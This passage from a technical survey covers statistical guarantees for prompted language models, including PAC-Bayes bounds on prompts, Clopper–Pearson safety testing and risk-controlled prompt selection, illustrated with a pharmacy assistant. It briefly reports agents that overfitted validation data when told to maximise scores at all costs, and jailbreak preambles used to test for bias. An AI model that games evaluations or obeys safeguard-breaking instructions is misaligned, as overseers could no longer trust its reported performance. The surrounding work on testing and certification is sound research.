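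Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked newer models to state their probabilities. In one task, the prompt described eight invented classes of protein and gave the prior probability of each class and how likely it was to produce each experimental result. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the right class was more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal on problems with an exact formula. On harder problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly until it could run code.

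The success with reasoning doesn't support the theorems, because the models wrote out Bayes' rule and calculated the answer. The theorems concern the probabilities of the next token and don't depend on a written calculation. A model that can do the calculation when asked may not weigh possible tasks the same way when it reads a system message.

Filbry and colleagues also asked for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above one threshold or another. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers contradicted each other in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule of probability. When they asked within one conversation, the share of scenarios with contradictions fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Proofs that assume a model has a single prior over tasks for every prompt therefore have less support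 than results from one conversation suggest.

### Whether examples select a task or teach one

Experiments with wrong labels test a different premise, that examples only help the model find a task it already knows. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports that Min and colleagues gave models examples with random labels in 2022 and found that accuracy hardly fell. Wies and colleagues' lemma predicts this result, since the model can recognise a task from the inputs alone.

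Flipped labels are a harder test than random labels. According to *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), researchers still count the original answer as correct when labels are random, but a model given flipped labels has to infer the new rule, such as labeling a favorable film review "negative". According to Krishna Kumar, Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that models of about GPT-3's size could eventually follow flipped labels, while smaller models could not.

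Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Given eight correctly labelled film reviews as examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of new reviews correctly on one dataset. When the example labels were flipped, it followed the new rule on 52.6% of the new reviews and gave the ordinary answer on the rest. The paper's main claim is that models never overrode the usual meaning of a label, but its measure counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both when there are only two labels. The 52.6% figure is more informative, and shows that the model followed neither rule reliably.

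A model that knows the swapped task but gives it a low starting probability could produce the same result. Suppose the ordinary meaning of the labels starts out 256 times as likely as the swapped meaning, and each flipped example doubles the odds of the swap. The odds are even after eight examples and 256 to 1 in favour of the swap after sixteen. Krishna Kumar stopped at eight, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model is unable to learn the new rule or just needs more examples.

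The trend counts against the lemma's prediction that more examples make the original task more certain even if their labels are wrong. On the film reviews, one flipped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. This doesn't formally contradict the theorem, which requires far more than eight examples. But if a model still follows flipped labels when given that many examples, at least one of the theorem's premises must be false for that model.

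Factors other than size also affect whether a model learns flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* found that a state-space model and a hybrid that adds attention, each with just over a billion parameters, learned them on some tasks. Hahn and Goyal's theory fits such results better than a theory that assumes a fixed list of tasks, because "classify the review, then swap the answer" combines two familiar operations and has a short description.

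Neither outcome gives a developer an approximate guarantee. Krishna Kumar's prompts also told the model to classify sentiment in the ordinary way, which contradicted the examples. The model followed the instruction about half the time and the examples about half the time.

### Seven theories of what transformers can do

Proofs about in-context learning usually assume that training produces an accurate predictor. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) provides evidence on this assumption, although the seven theories it compares are not about in-context learning. Six are about what a transformer can compute before it outputs a token, and the seventh is about what it can easily learn.

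The researchers derived each theory's prediction for 19 tasks, such as finding the majority value in a string of bits, looking up an item in a list, checking nested brackets and deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. They then trained small transformers on the tasks and tested them on new inputs, first of the training length and then up to eight times as long. They also gave five pretrained language models, including GPT-5, a written description of each task and three examples, with reasoning turned off. They counted a task as easy if a model scored at least 90%, adjusted for guessing, on the largest inputs.

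| Theory and its main idea | Correct for small transformers, same lengths | Correct for small transformers, longer inputs | Correct for pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free: each attention head reads one earlier position | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰: circuits of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰: the same circuits with gates that can also count | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
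| C-RASP: programs that count over earlier positions | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC: machines that exchange messages in a few rounds | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO: little information can pass from earlier text to later text | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity: tasks are hard to learn if changing one bit often changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| For comparison: calling every task hard | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

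C-RASP did best overall, but it wrongly predicted that small transformers would fail to look up an item in a list. For pretrained models, predicting that every task would be hard would have beaten all seven theories. Only two tasks counted as easy for these models: checking whether a list contains a given bit, and checking whether two points in a graph are directly linked.

Predictions that a task was hard were right much more often than predictions that it was easy. A proof that some transformer can do a task doesn't show that training will produce one that does. For example, transformers can in principle decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, but the small transformers, trained on 65,536 eight-bit strings, got only 50% to 59% of sampled training cases right. When training fails like this, a guarantee that assumes accurate pretraining is unsupported, and these scores don't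 provide a small error bound to replace it.

A theory can also correctly predict that a model will fail but give the wrong reason. According to several theories, the odd-or-even task is impossible for the simplified transformers they study, but Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to training.

Small transformers also learned to find the majority value, even in longer strings, while the pretrained models failed on long inputs. A developer therefore can't predict what a commercial model will do from its architecture alone. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks it had failed without it, so a model's success can also depend on a setting that these theories leave out.

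## Generalisation bounds computed for a chosen prompt

A developer can get a generalisation bound for a prompt without knowing how the model uses it. While the model's weights stay fixed, each prompt turns the model into a fixed rule for answering inputs. Choosing a prompt means choosing one of these rules, so in learning theory's terms the prompt is the hypothesis. The finite-class bound treats all possible prompts equally, but a PAC-Bayes bound can use a language model to favour English prompts over gibberish.

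### The bound for a single prompt

Before looking at any test cases, the developer fixes a prior P, which gives every possible prompt a probability. A language model can supply the prior because it assigns a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. It doesn't have to be the same model that the prompt will control.

The derivation has four steps:

1. Take one prompt h and n independent cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error exceeds its measured error by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²).
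2. Allow each prompt its own chance of failure, δ · P(h), so that likely prompts get more of the total.
3. Set exp(−2nε²) equal to δ · P(h) and solve for ε.
4. Add up the allowances. The prior probabilities sum to at most 1, so the chance that the bound fails for any prompt is at most δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, for every prompt at once,

true error ≤ measured error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

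The penalty, ln(1/P(h)), is the prompt's negative log-probability in nats. With a uniform prior, P(h) is 1/|H| and the formula becomes the finite-class bound. For a 50-token prompt, the uniform penalty was 541 nats. If the prior is instead a language model, and the prompt is natural enough to average 2.5 nats per token, the penalty is 125 nats. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the last term of the bound then falls from 52 percentage points to 25.

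The general PAC-Bayes bound also applies when a developer picks a prompt at random from some distribution. Its penalty is the KL divergence of that distribution from the prior, which equals ln(1/P(h)) when the developer always uses the same prompt h.

The penalty works because few prompts can have a short description. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states that at most 2^k rules can have descriptions of k bits or less. A penalty of 125 nats is about 180 bits. With so few candidates, none is likely to fit a large sample by luck.

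The bound covers every prompt, so it applies to the chosen one however the developer found it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same point about models after further training. The pharmacy could therefore rewrite its system message after every failure and rerun the same messages without invalidating the bound, although doing so would invalidate an ordinary clean test. The bound can also account for the model's random sampling if we count the random numbers that pick the tokens as part of each case. The reinforcement-learning paper also rewrites the sampling to handle this randomness.

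### Image classifiers

Akinwande and colleagues applied this idea to CLIP. Each category has its own prompt, and the hypothesis is the full set of prompts, so their penalties add up. The researchers used a greedy search to extend each prompt one token at a time, choosing the token that gave the fewest errors on the training images. They took the prior from LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta. Their bounds hold with 99% confidence and use a version of the formula that replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(n/δ) + 2 and 2n with 2n − 1.

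| Images and prompts | Error on training images | Finite-class bound | PAC-Bayes bound | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, greedy search | 2.3% | 12.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-100, greedy search | 14.2% | 47.1% | 26.6% | 18.0% |
| OfficeHome, greedy search | 7.0% | 60.1% | 26.0% | 11.5% |
| ImageNet, handwritten prompts | 24.3% | 44.8% | 31.9% | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10, greedy search, 20 images per category | 2.0% | 167.5% | 63.4% | 13.8% |

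We can infer the penalties from these figures. The ten prompts in the first row total about 100 tokens, and their penalty is about 1,080 nats under a uniform prior and about 140 under LLaMA's. On ImageNet, the penalty for the handwritten prompts is about 15 nats per category, or nearly 15,000 in total, but ImageNet has more than a million training images to offset it.

Prompts also seem to be hard to overfit. When Akinwande and colleagues gave some training images random labels, accuracy fell on both the training images and new images. A neural network with trainable weights can often memorise random labels, but a few tokens can't store that much. The search can still find strange prompts that work. One run restricted to English words produced prompts containing "froggery" and "babooism" and had an error of 3.3% on new images.

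A classifier with a tighter bound isn't always more accurate. With 20 images per category, an ordinary linear classifier trained on CLIP's features had an error of 3.8% on new CIFAR-10 images, compared with 13.8% for the prompts, but its PAC-Bayes bound was 259%, compared with 63.4% for the prompts. Akinwande and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis doesn't explain why CLIP has good prompts to find, which depends on how well CLIP itself generalises.

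### Hate speech and a small sample

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and few developers have that many labelled cases. Madras and colleagues tried to get a useful bound from a few hundred. They optimised prompts that make Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, decide whether an online comment is hate speech, and used a formula that is tighter when the measured error is small:

true error ≤ m + √(2mC/n) + 2C/n, with C = ln(1/P(h)) + ln(2√n/δ)

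Here m is the measured error. If m is zero, only the last term remains, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

They made the prior more informative by telling the language model in a short introduction that a prompt for detecting hate speech would follow. This cut the penalty for "Does this input contain hate speech?" from 39.6 to 26.9 nats. A search that minimised the bound then found "Is this hate speech?", whose penalty was only 17.4 nats. This prompt had a measured error of 13.1% and an error of 11.2% on test comments. The bound on its error was 46.8% at 90% confidence.

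That figure doesn't match the sample size given for it, 160 comments. With n = 160 and δ = 0.1, C is 17.4 + 5.5 = 22.9, and the bound is

0.131 + 0.194 + 0.287 = 0.61

The sample size of 160 is probably a mistake. A sample of about 255 gives the published 0.468, and the other bounds in the same comparison fit samples of roughly 255 to 280. Elsewhere, the paper says that its results used 150 to 300 examples. The difference matters because guessing "yes" or "no" at random has an error of 50%, so a bound of 46.8% is slightly better than guessing and one of 61% is worse. Madras and colleagues say that even 46.8% may not be low enough to be useful.

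The formula also assumes that the sample size was fixed in advance, but the search tested promising prompts on more comments, so the sample size depended on the results. Allowing for every size up to 300 would add about 5.7 nats to the penalty.

The penalty may still help a search avoid overfitting. When the search optimised accuracy alone, it found a long prompt listing race, religion and other characteristics. That prompt had the lowest measured error, 8.7%, but its error on the test comments was 14.1%. Its penalty was 83.3 nats and its bound was a vacuous 163%. But the evidence that shorter prompts generalise better is weak, because the confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap.

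Madras and colleagues also tried an introduction optimised to make good prompts from an earlier search more likely. The resulting prompt had the lowest test error, 10.4%, and a bound of 69.5%. A prior like this is legitimate only if the earlier search used different comments from those used to compute the bound, because the prior must not depend on the sample.

Testing on held-out comments would have given a much stronger guarantee. If the developer had measured the same 13.1% error on 255 held-out comments, Hoeffding's inequality would put the true error below 20% with the same confidence.

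### Longer prompts and prompts written by agents

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask how much the sample must grow as the prompt gets longer. They prove a bound that holds for all prompts of up to L tokens at once. Akinwande and colleagues' bounds came three years earlier, although Yu, Liu and colleagues believe theirs is the first generalisation result for prompting. For long prompts, the new bound needs about 16 times as many cases as the finite-class bound.

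They also prove a lower bound. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a sample of 1,000 cases, prompts can overfit almost completely for some transformer and some distribution of cases. With probability at least 95%, some prompt of about 460 tokens has a success rate on the sample that differs from its true success rate by at least 95 percentage points. The transformer in the proof is built to memorise, so the result doesn't show that commercial models behave this way. But it does rule out a much better bound that holds for every model and treats all prompts alike. A developer who wants a tighter bound has to assume something about the model or use a prior that favours some prompts over others.

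AI agents can now search for prompts, and they can try far more of them than a person could. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied agents that searched for good machine-learning models by checking each attempt against a validation set. A second agent compressed the winning strategy into at most 32 tokens, and a third tried to reproduce the result using only this message and the training data. The third agent came within 5% of the original performance, or exceeded it, for 38 of 41 strategies. A short message was therefore usually enough to convey most of what even a long search had found.

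The researchers then told agents to maximise their validation scores at all costs and gave them direct access to the validation data. In 38 of 102 cases, the result was more than 10% better on the validation data than on new data. None of these 38 results survived compression into 128 tokens. The same might happen if an agent added to the pharmacy's system message the exact wording of every customer message that had caused a violation. The new system message would pass the sample, but its length would give it a high penalty.

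Bertran and colleagues use a formula that treats all 32-token messages as equally likely. With 5,000 validation cases and a vocabulary of 50,000, it allows a gap of 19 percentage points. They suggest that a language-model prior would tighten this, but how to build one for agents' messages is still an open question. Their agents write in a dense technical shorthand, to which an ordinary language model may assign low probability.

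### Certifying the pharmacy's system message

Suppose the pharmacy's system message has 200 tokens and a penalty of 500 nats, or 2.5 nats per token. The developer has run it on n customer messages without a violation and wants to certify with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

For a sample without violations, the zero-failure formula can replace Hoeffding's inequality in the derivation. If the developer used the sample to write the system message, the limit on the violation rate is about

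(500 + ln(1/δ)) / n

A test on fresh cases has no penalty, so only ln(1/δ) remains, which is about 3 at 95% confidence. Reusing the sample therefore takes about 168 times as many cases (503/3).

The published formulas differ in detail, and the one in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) comes close to this limit.

| Method | Cases needed, with no violations |
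|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, formula used by Akinwande and colleagues | 26 billion |
| PAC-Bayes, formula used by Madras and colleagues | 10 million |
| PAC-Bayes, formula used by Lamb and colleagues | 5 million |
| Fresh test set | 30,000 |

The first formula does so badly because its penalty shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. This matters little when errors are a few per cent, as on CIFAR-10, but it is a serious weakness when violations are rare.

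Longer system messages need proportionally more data. At the same 2.5 nats per token, a 5,000-token message would have a penalty of 12,500 nats and need about 125 million cases, even with the best of these formulas.

The developer can reduce the penalty by fixing most of the text before looking at the data. Suppose the pharmacy freezes a 200-token draft and then uses the sample only to insert a ten-token sentence. Under a prior conditioned on the draft, the new words contribute about 25 nats to the penalty and their position contributes 5. The number of cases needed falls to about 330,000, which is still eleven times the size of the fresh test but might be practical for a company with a large archive of labelled conversations.

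### When the same data must choose and certify

A PAC-Bayes bound is useful when the developer can't spare any data for a separate test. For example, each case might need a pharmacist's judgement, and the developer might have only a few hundred cases and want to use them all to improve the system message. The bound also helps if the developer has already looked at all the data and can't collect more.

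Even then, the advantage can be small. Lamb and colleagues compared the two approaches for safety classifiers whose weights they had adjusted slightly. With 792 labelled examples, the PAC-Bayes bound was tighter only when they held out less than about 10% of the data (80 examples) for a separate test. The threshold was also about 10% with 1,344 examples. Some of their adjustments took only 80 bits (about 55 nats) to describe. A system message with a penalty of 500 nats would do much worse in the same comparison.

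Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) offer a compromise that needs no prior over prompts. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, they optimise system messages for models that decide whether to block a request as an attack. Their first method generates N candidate messages using one set of data and tests them all on another. It divides δ equally among the candidates, discards any whose upper bound on missed attacks is too high, and picks the remaining one that blocks the fewest harmless requests. If no candidate passes, it returns nothing.

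Choosing among N drafts adds a penalty of only ln N. For the pharmacy, testing 20 finished drafts would take about 60,000 cases without a violation, and testing 1,000 drafts would take about 100,000. A penalty of 500 nats corresponds to choosing among e⁵⁰⁰ equally likely drafts, far more than any developer writes.

In the first method, all the candidates may fail. Jawad and colleagues' second method therefore lets the search continue after receiving some feedback from the test data. It first calculates a limit from the training data. If the test data support that limit, the search receives only confirmation that the check succeeded. Otherwise, it receives a rounded result, and the check uses up part of a fixed budget. The search stops when the budget runs out, before it has received enough information about the test data to overfit them. In experiments on four datasets, the certified system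 messages stayed within the target rate of missed attacks on further held-out data.

### What a bound on the average leaves out

All these bounds limit an average over cases like those in the sample. The violation rate can still be much higher among the parents who ask for a child's dose, as it can when a test on ordinary traffic finds no violations.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *StepCOPS*, warn that a good mean score can conceal rare failures. Instead of a mean, they certify a floor for the safety score that at most 10% of a model's responses fall below. The method uses 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each of 24 combinations of model, system message and settings, and another 2,500 to test the proposals. The floor is more informative than a mean, but it doesn't limit how bad the worst 10% can be, so an assistant that stated a dose in 5% of its responses could still have an excellent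 floor.

A prompt can also fit its distribution too well. Suppose that nearly all the sampled parents mention one brand of children's paracetamol, and a search produces the instruction "Refer anyone who mentions this brand". This short instruction has a low penalty and would pass a fresh test on similar messages. If the pharmacy starts selling another brand, the violation rate could jump without contradicting the bound. *TextReg* (2026) addresses this problem by discouraging prompts that are both long and full of narrowly applicable instructions. That may produce more robust prompts, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to a new distribution.

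### When the model has already seen the data

The derivation assumes that the frozen model is independent of the sample. If the model's training data included the sampled cases, that assumption is false, and the first step of the derivation fails even for a single prompt that the developer chose in advance.

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 1,000 public test questions. With the prompt "Is this hate speech?", it makes no errors on those questions but is wrong on 20% of new ones. The formula used by Madras and colleagues, with the same penalty of 17.4 nats and 90% confidence, would put the true error below 4.8%. The penalty accounts for the information about the sample that the prompt could contain, but the model's weights contain far more.

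The published results may have this problem. Akinwande and colleagues point out that it arises even if CLIP's pretraining data included only the training images and not the test images, because the bound is calculated from the training images. They cite an analysis by CLIP's developers that found overlapping data had only a small effect, which is reassuring about accuracy but does not restore the guarantee. The hate-speech comments that Madras and colleagues used were public before Gemini 2.0 Flash came out, so that model may also have been trained on them.

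The language model that supplies the prior must also be independent of the sample. If it has seen the cases, it may give a high probability to prompts that happen to suit them. But the person or agent who writes the prompt can study the sample freely, because the bound covers every prompt they might write.

Contamination also invalidates a fresh test, because the model has already trained on the questions. Bertran and colleagues recommend using data collected after the model's training ended. The pharmacy can easily use recent customer messages, but it would have to check that the provider doesn't train on its traffic. Otherwise, the next version of the model might have seen the test messages.

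## Guarantees from testing a fixed system message on sampled inputs

Testing a finished system message on fresh inputs requires no theory of how the model works. The tester sends prompts, a judge labels the responses, and the statistics use only the labels. Because this treats the model as a black box, it works for commercial models whose weights are secret, provided the company doesn't change the model without telling anyone. It works equally well for a whole product that includes filters.

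### When some responses fail

A run without failures is the simplest case, but many tests will find a few. The Clopper–Pearson interval covers those too. If k of n independent responses break the rule, its upper limit is the violation rate p that solves

P(k or fewer failures in n tests, if the rate is p) = δ

With k = 0, this is the formula for a clean run. Jawad and colleagues use the same limit for the share of attacks that a guardrail misses, and compute it as a quantile of a beta distribution. At 95% confidence, it gives the pharmacy these figures:

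| Failures | Upper limit after 3,000 tests | Tests needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 10,500 |
| 10 | 0.57% | 17,000 |

The tester must fix the number of tests in advance. Suppose the assistant's true violation rate is exactly 0.1%. It then has a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000 messages, as intended. If the pharmacy responds to a single failure by extending the test to 4,700 messages, and passes the assistant if it doesn't fail again, the chance of passing rises to about 7.6%. Nazeri and colleagues show that the limits jump abruptly as results come in, so a tester who watches them will be tempted to stop when they look favorable.

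### Several drafts, and harm that comes in degrees

A pharmacy with several drafts may also care how bad a response is, and not only whether it breaks the rule. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, give a procedure for this case:

1. Write a list of candidate prompts.
2. Choose a loss, which scores a single response. It could be a toxicity score between 0 and 1.
3. Choose a risk measure, which turns the losses over the whole population into one number. It could be the mean, or the loss that 95% of responses stay below.
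4. Set the highest acceptable risk, α, and the acceptable chance of a false guarantee, δ.
5. Run every candidate on a sample of inputs from the distribution it will meet in use, and score the responses.
6. Compute an upper bound on each candidate's risk, dividing δ among the candidates.
7. Keep the candidates whose bound is at most α.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt that passes has a true risk of at most α. Because the guarantee covers all of these prompts, the developer can use the same data to pick the most helpful one. If no prompt passes, the developer has to improve the prompts or the model. The first method of Jawad and colleagues has the same structure.

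Hoeffding's inequality, or a tighter inequality of the same kind, can bound the mean loss. For other risk measures, Zollo and colleagues bound the whole distribution of losses at once. This gives the developer bounds on any quantile, or on the average loss among the worst 5% of responses, without having to loosen them for each added measure. The method can also limit how unevenly losses fall on different people. In one experiment, the researchers required summaries of patients' questions to be of fairly even quality, and the prompt that met this requirement produced slightly worse summaries on average.

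Their main experiment used Flan-T5-XXL, an open Google model with 11 billion parameters, and 20 candidate system messages. A classifier scored the toxicity of the model's answers to 3,500 requests. The researchers required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of answers would have a toxicity score of at most 0.05. The system message with the best helpfulness score told the chatbot to provide accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly. It failed the requirement, and with it the chatbot suggested a bomb when a user asked how to sabotage a roller coaster. The most helpful message that passed told the chatbot to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind, and with that message the chatbot refused the same request.

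Neither message mentions safety, so a developer could hardly have predicted the difference by reading them. The guarantee is loose, however, and like the safety floor of Shihab and colleagues, it doesn't limit how bad the remaining 7.5% of answers can be. Zollo and colleagues suggest bounding more extreme quantiles in future work.

When a response can only keep or break a rule, tail measures give no information beyond the mean loss. If a violation has a loss of 1 and anything else a loss of 0, the average loss among the worst 1% of responses is a hundred times the violation rate, up to a maximum of 1. The pharmacy would benefit from tail measures only if it graded violations by severity, for example by assigning a higher loss to a dangerous overdose than to a dose copied correctly from the packet.

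### Correcting for a known change in the inputs

Suppose the pharmacy has 30,000 labelled responses from the summer, when 1% of messages asked for a child's dose. In the flu season, 3% do. Zollo and colleagues correct for such a change by giving each input a weight:

weight = probability of the input in the new distribution / its probability in the old one

Here the weight is 3 for dose questions and 0.98 for all others. The method keeps each old case with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. The pharmacy would keep all 300 dose questions and about 9,700 of the 29,700 other messages, leaving 10,000 cases in the winter proportions. If none is a violation, the limit is 0.03%. Without the correction, the limit from the full archive would have been 0.01%.

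This weighting is valid if the same input leads to the same losses, with the same probabilities, before and after the change. This is safe to assume when the model, the system message and the judge stay the same. The old sample must also contain every type of input that occurs in the new one, because weighting can't account for a question that nobody asked in the summer.

In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The new inputs don't need labels. To allow for errors in the weights, the method raises its limit on the share of responses above any given loss by

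ε / (1 − ε)

where ε is the widest gap between the upper and lower estimates of any input's weight. This makes the method nearly useless for rare violations. If the pharmacy knows only that the weight of dose questions is between 2.9 and 3.1, ε is 0.2 and the limit on the violation rate rises by 25 percentage points. To keep the increase to 0.01 points, the pharmacy would have to know every weight to within 0.0001.

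The method is better suited to medians, and Zollo and colleagues tested it on median toxicity. They had about 40,000 scored answers to ordinary requests and 39,000 unscored requests from people trying to provoke a chatbot. The uncorrected bound, calculated from the ordinary requests, put median toxicity at no more than 0.00078. This was slightly too low for the hostile requests, where the observed median was 0.00083. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held but was almost 19 times the observed median.

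Skipping the correction can have much worse results than that. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tests models that answer a question only if their stated confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise pass it on. The thresholds were set using ARC, a set of science questions, to keep the error rate at or below 20%. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, the same method gave an error rate of 31% for Qwen2.5-7B and almost 50% for Llama 3.1 8B. Certifying each question set separately with Clopper–Pearson bounds was safer but often impossible. Three combinations of model and question set passed at an error limit of 20%, and none passed at 10%.

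Reweighting needs at least a sample of the new inputs. When the inputs change in ways the developer hasn't noticed, as happens in deployment, the developer has no such sample from which to estimate the weights.

### Limiting the damage from bad examples

Users sometimes put misleading material into a prompt, such as wrongly labelled examples or a document with errors. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) limit how much such material can lower a model's performance. The 2025 version was titled *Safe and Efficient In-Context Learning via Risk Control*.

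A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. Earlier work found that when the examples in the prompt are wrong, the model's provisional answer is often best at an intermediate layer and gets worse in the later ones. Wynn and colleagues therefore read off the provisional answer after each layer in the second half of the stack and return the first one whose probability reaches a threshold λ. If none does, the software discards the user's material and returns the model's answer to the question alone.

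To choose λ, the developer compares the model's answer with that baseline. On a classification question, the loss is 1 if the material turned a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The average loss is the share of questions where the material made the answer wrong minus the share where it corrected the answer. The developer sets a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, and tests the thresholds on a calibration sample as Prompt Risk Control tests prompts.

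The statistical test requires losses between 0 and 1. Earlier researchers met this requirement by setting negative losses to zero, which ignores every answer that the material improved. Wynn and colleagues instead add 1 to both the loss and the tolerance and divide each by 2, so a tolerance of 0.05 becomes 0.525.

The tests covered eight classification tasks with four Llama models, and questions about short passages with an older model, T5-Large. The average loss stayed within the tolerance in every case. On the classification tasks, with a tolerance of 5 points, the models used 53% fewer layers than with the earlier approach. On the passage questions, the software fell back to the baseline for 3.0% of the questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of the others. When it did so for a question with a misleading passage, the baseline answer was better than the early answer 71% of the time.

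The guarantee allows gains for some users to offset losses for others. Suppose half the users supply helpful material, which corrects 20% of their answers, and half supply harmful material, which makes 30% of theirs wrong. The average loss is 5 percentage points, so the threshold passes. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no strong guarantee for worst-case prompts and leave rare, high-stakes violations to future work.

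The pharmacy would also have to change the baseline to keep the system message, because a model that discards everything in the prompt except the question discards that message too. The guarantee would then limit how much a customer's examples can raise the violation rate above the baseline's, but it wouldn't limit the baseline's own rate. Certifying a small increase takes many cases. A test that finds no violations can normally use a smaller sample, but that doesn't apply to a loss that can be positive or negative. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and a measured change of zero, Hoeffding's inequality requires about six million cases. The developer also needs access to the model's layers, so the method isn't black-box.

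### Programs that generate the test prompts

All these certificates require prompts drawn independently from a well-defined distribution. Customer traffic can serve as that distribution, but a tester may want to study situations that customers rarely bring up. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming language for defining a distribution of prompts and computing a certificate for it.

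A Lumos program starts with a graph whose nodes hold pieces of a scenario and whose edges connect pieces that belong together. For the pharmacy, nodes could be medicines, symptoms and ages, with edges from each medicine to the symptoms it treats. The program picks a medicine at random, then one of its symptoms and an age, and fills in a template to make a prompt such as "My 6-year-old has a fever. How much ibuprofen can I give?" It sends the prompt to the assistant, and a judge marks the response as a success or failure. After n independent repetitions, the program uses the number of successes to compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of success.

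Chaudhary and colleagues show that the language can express several certificates that other papers had programmed separately:

- For safety in conversations, the nodes are questions that invite harmful answers, and edges connect questions with similar meanings. The program asks three questions along a random path, and the conversation counts as safe only if all three answers are. In another version, the next question depends on whether the model complied with the last one.
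- For bias, the program builds a random preamble from instructions intended to break a model's safeguards. It then asks the model to complete the same sentence about a male and a female engineer, and a classifier checks whether the answers differ in how they regard the person.
- For medical knowledge, the graph contains about 17,000 diseases and four million relations. The program picks a drug, a disease it treats and a disease that makes it dangerous, and asks the model to identify the drug from the two diseases.

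The first of these is useful for the pharmacy because it certifies conversations instead of single replies. If 0.1% of replies state a dose, and replies are independent, about 1% of ten-reply conversations contain a dose. A certificate for whole conversations needs no assumption about how replies depend on each other.

Chaudhary and colleagues also wrote new certificates for models that answer questions about images. A driving simulator drew road scenes, and two open models answered one yes-or-no question about each. These are the 95% intervals for the share of correct answers:

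| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Does the vehicle need to stop? | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Does the vehicle need to stop? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 76–88% | 81–91% |

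The stated sample size of 200 scenes per interval can't be right for all of them, because the measured share for Qwen2-VL on right turns in clear weather is 83.2%, which isn't a whole number of scenes out of 200. A sample of 250 would fit both that figure and its interval. Each interval has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the twelve is wrong could be as high as 60%.

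Chaudhary and colleagues call Qwen2-VL's result on right turns in the rain a critical safety risk. The correct answer to that question was always yes, and their example of a failure is a reply that a turn isn't advisable because visibility is poor. They call this reply more cautious than necessary, whereas a reply from LLaVA directed a car to drive on towards a barrier. Each error counts equally as one wrong answer, so a low interval shows that a model's answers often differ from the answer key but doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

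The main statistical advantage of Lumos is that its programs draw prompts independently from a known distribution. The tester still has to keep the rest of the set-up constant. The judge, for instance, needs a new session for each response and mustn't reuse cached answers or change between runs. A Lumos program can also average results from *BEAVER* (2025), a tool that bounds all the responses to a single prompt. BEAVER's own certificates include Clopper–Pearson intervals for the share of prompts it classes as risky.

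The test distribution may not resemble the messages people send. Suppose the pharmacy's program combines 50 medicines, 18 ages, 20 symptoms and 30 templates, which makes 540,000 prompts if every combination is allowed. Finding no violations in a random sample of 3,000 limits the violation rate on those 540,000 prompts to 0.1%. A parent who writes "she's 14kg, the bottle says 5ml, is that ok" has used none of the 30 templates, so the bound doesn't cover that message.

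### When the judge is wrong

The judge either flags a violation or misses it, and a miss is an error by the judge. Therefore

true violation rate ≤ rate of flagged responses + rate of judge errors

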